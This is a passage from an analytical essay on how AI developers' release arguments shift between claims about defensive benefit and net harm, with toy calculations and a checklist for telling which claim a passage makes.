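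The foreword could have said "and maintainers have begun to fix them", which is just as short and much easier to defend. That wording wouldn't have required a table of patch rates, which doesn't belong in a foreword. The original sentence also appears in a list of AI's benefits, so a reader could easily count the same defence twice if a separate risk assessment has already allowed for it.

#### From a long-run advantage to release now

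In its December 2025 statement on cyber resilience, OpenAI called its work "a sustained, long-term investment in giving defenders an advantage". It was describing its spending on security, not arguing for a particular release date. Anyone using a long-term advantage to argue for immediate general release would need to show that waiting would put that advantage at risk.

Suppose an immediate general release adds 50 units of harm in its first year and 10 in its second, then lowers harm by 20 units a year as defenders get ahead. After five years, the net change in harm is zero. Now suppose the developer spends the first year on a restricted release that lowers harm by 25 units. General release in the second year then adds 20 units, because defenders have already patched a good deal, and lowers harm by 20 units a year after that. Over the five years, harm is 65 units lower than if the developer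 had released the model to everyone at the start.

Defenders end up equally well off under both plans, so their eventual advantage is no reason to prefer the first. Saxe would dispute the example, since he thinks the best defensive tools will come from people whom a restricted release leaves out. If he is right, the yearly gain of 20 units would start later under the second plan. That is an argument against delay, but it depends on how much those people would build in the extra year. A forecast that defenders will eventually win doesn't show how much they would build.

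#### From defenders' access to everyone's

Tse and colleagues write that open release places model weights "directly in the hands of defenders". Elsewhere they write that it "exposes a model to every tier at once". The tiers are four groups of possible misusers, from ordinary users to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. Both statements are true of the same release, but the first would be misleading alone, and they deserve credit for including the second.

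They also explain why the groups can't be judged separately. An ordinary user may lack the skill to strip out a model's safeguards, but a professional team can do it once and put the altered version online for everyone. A developer who calculates M by adding up what each group could do alone will therefore underestimate it.

Anthropic's argument for Glasswing matched the access it granted. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the company as calling the project "an urgent attempt to put these capabilities to work for defensive purposes". That purpose supports giving vetted defenders a head start, as Anthropic did.

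In a later post about attackers' techniques, Anthropic said it was committed to "putting the most powerful tools in the hands of defenders first". The word "first" implies that others will get the tools later, a step that needs its own justification. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights because "safety evaluations and release preparations were complete". That reason concerns the model and the company's readiness, and doesn't mention whether the vetted partners or anyone else had finished patching.

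#### From cyber defence to dangers in other fields

Better software patches do nothing to stop a biological weapon, but general terms such as "resilience" and "safety" can hide this. Tse and colleagues count public education about misinformation, stronger cybersecurity and checks on orders for synthetic DNA as societal resilience, and their formula represents them all with a single R. A developer who took this literally might accept more biological risk because banks had become harder to hack. Tse and colleagues probably don't intend this, since the red lines they adopt, which mark unacceptable outcomes, are specific to each field. Giving each field its own R would be safer.

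Readers could make a similar mistake with Anthropic's August report. The forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises the report's main threats as misaligned AI, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Glasswing is first on the list of benefits, but it does little to address most of those threats directly.

A developer can legitimately weigh protection in one field against danger in another if it says that it is doing so. Suppose a model's cyber misuse adds 10 units of harm, its use for defensive hardening averts 30, and its misuse in biology adds 60. Cyber harm falls by 20 units, but total harm rises by 40. The developer could argue that the model's other benefits are worth those 40 units, which would be an offset claim, but it couldn't say that the model makes people safer overall. Nor would the reduction in cyber harm help it meet a limit on biological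 risk.

#### From AI's benefits to one release's

A release decision depends on what the new model adds. Few people would disagree with Anthropic's statement in its February report that "AI can have vast benefits as well as risks," but that statement is about AI in general. The 10,000 scientists using Anthropic's research tools in February were doing so before the new model came out in June, so their use isn't evidence of what that model adds.

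Anthropic partly avoided this shift by leaving out the industry's other contributions. Tse and colleagues guard against it more directly. They list four categories of benefits from open weights, then state that these "do not by themselves determine" whether any specific model's weights should be released online. Launch posts would be easier to judge if they included a similar sentence and then listed the benefits that depend on the specific model.

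### Telling which claim a passage makes

Readers can't use the words "benefit" and "defender" to tell which claim a writer is making. A more useful test is to remove part of the argument and see whether the rest still works.

1. Suppose no attack fails because of the model. Does the argument still work?
2. Suppose instead that the model is useful only for defence. Does it still work?
3. Is the evidence about failed attacks, or about something earlier, such as flaws found?
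4. Would the release admit the defenders whose work the writer cites, or did they already have access?
5. Do the defence and the danger concern the same field and the same period?

An argument that passes only the first test rests on the offset claim, and one that passes only the second rests on the hardening claim. An argument that fails both depends on both prevented harm and other benefits, so a reader should check for double counting. An argument that still holds without either kind of benefit probably rests on safeguards or on marginal risk, as the case for releasing Claude Fable 5 largely did.

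The benefits in OpenAI's statement of December 2025 serve a hardening claim, although the wording could suit either claim. OpenAI begins by saying that cyber capabilities bring "meaningful benefits for cyberdefense as well as new dual-use risks", which sets benefits beside risks as an offset claim would. But without the help to defenders, hardly any benefit would remain in the statement, which doesn't discuss medicine, education or economic growth.

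The strength of OpenAI's claim is less clear. The company said it was investing in safeguards to help ensure that powerful capabilities "primarily benefit defensive uses". This might mean that defensive use averts more harm than misuse causes, which is the strong hardening claim. It might also mean only that most people who use the capabilities are defenders, which is a much weaker claim. If 990 defensive requests each avert 0.02 units of harm and 10 malicious requests each add 5, then 99% of the use is defensive, but total harm still rises by about 30 units.

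OpenAI presented the balance as a goal, so the fairest reading is that it was making only the weak claim so far and wanted the strong one to become true. OpenAI did make one trade-off in the statement, accepting some misuse to avoid blocking defensive work. That is sensible if the blocked work would have prevented more harm than the accepted misuse causes, but OpenAI didn't compare the two.

OpenAI reported that its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text, had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. Attackers and defenders can both use that skill. OpenAI also said that Aardvark, its tool for finding and fixing flaws, had identified previously unknown flaws in open-source software. It gave no figures for the later stages, fixing flaws and preventing attacks, which is unsurprising for a tool still in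 private testing.

In OpenAI's statement, the danger and the defence were both in cybersecurity, so the argument did not shift between fields. It was less clear whether they fell in the same period, because OpenAI promised long-term work for defenders but expected its next models to be risky enough to need stronger safeguards. The company planned to give defenders extra capabilities through a vetted scheme, and said it was "still exploring the right boundary" between what everyone could have and what should stay restricted. Anyone who cites the statement in favour of general release therefore has to make their own argument for where that boundary should be.
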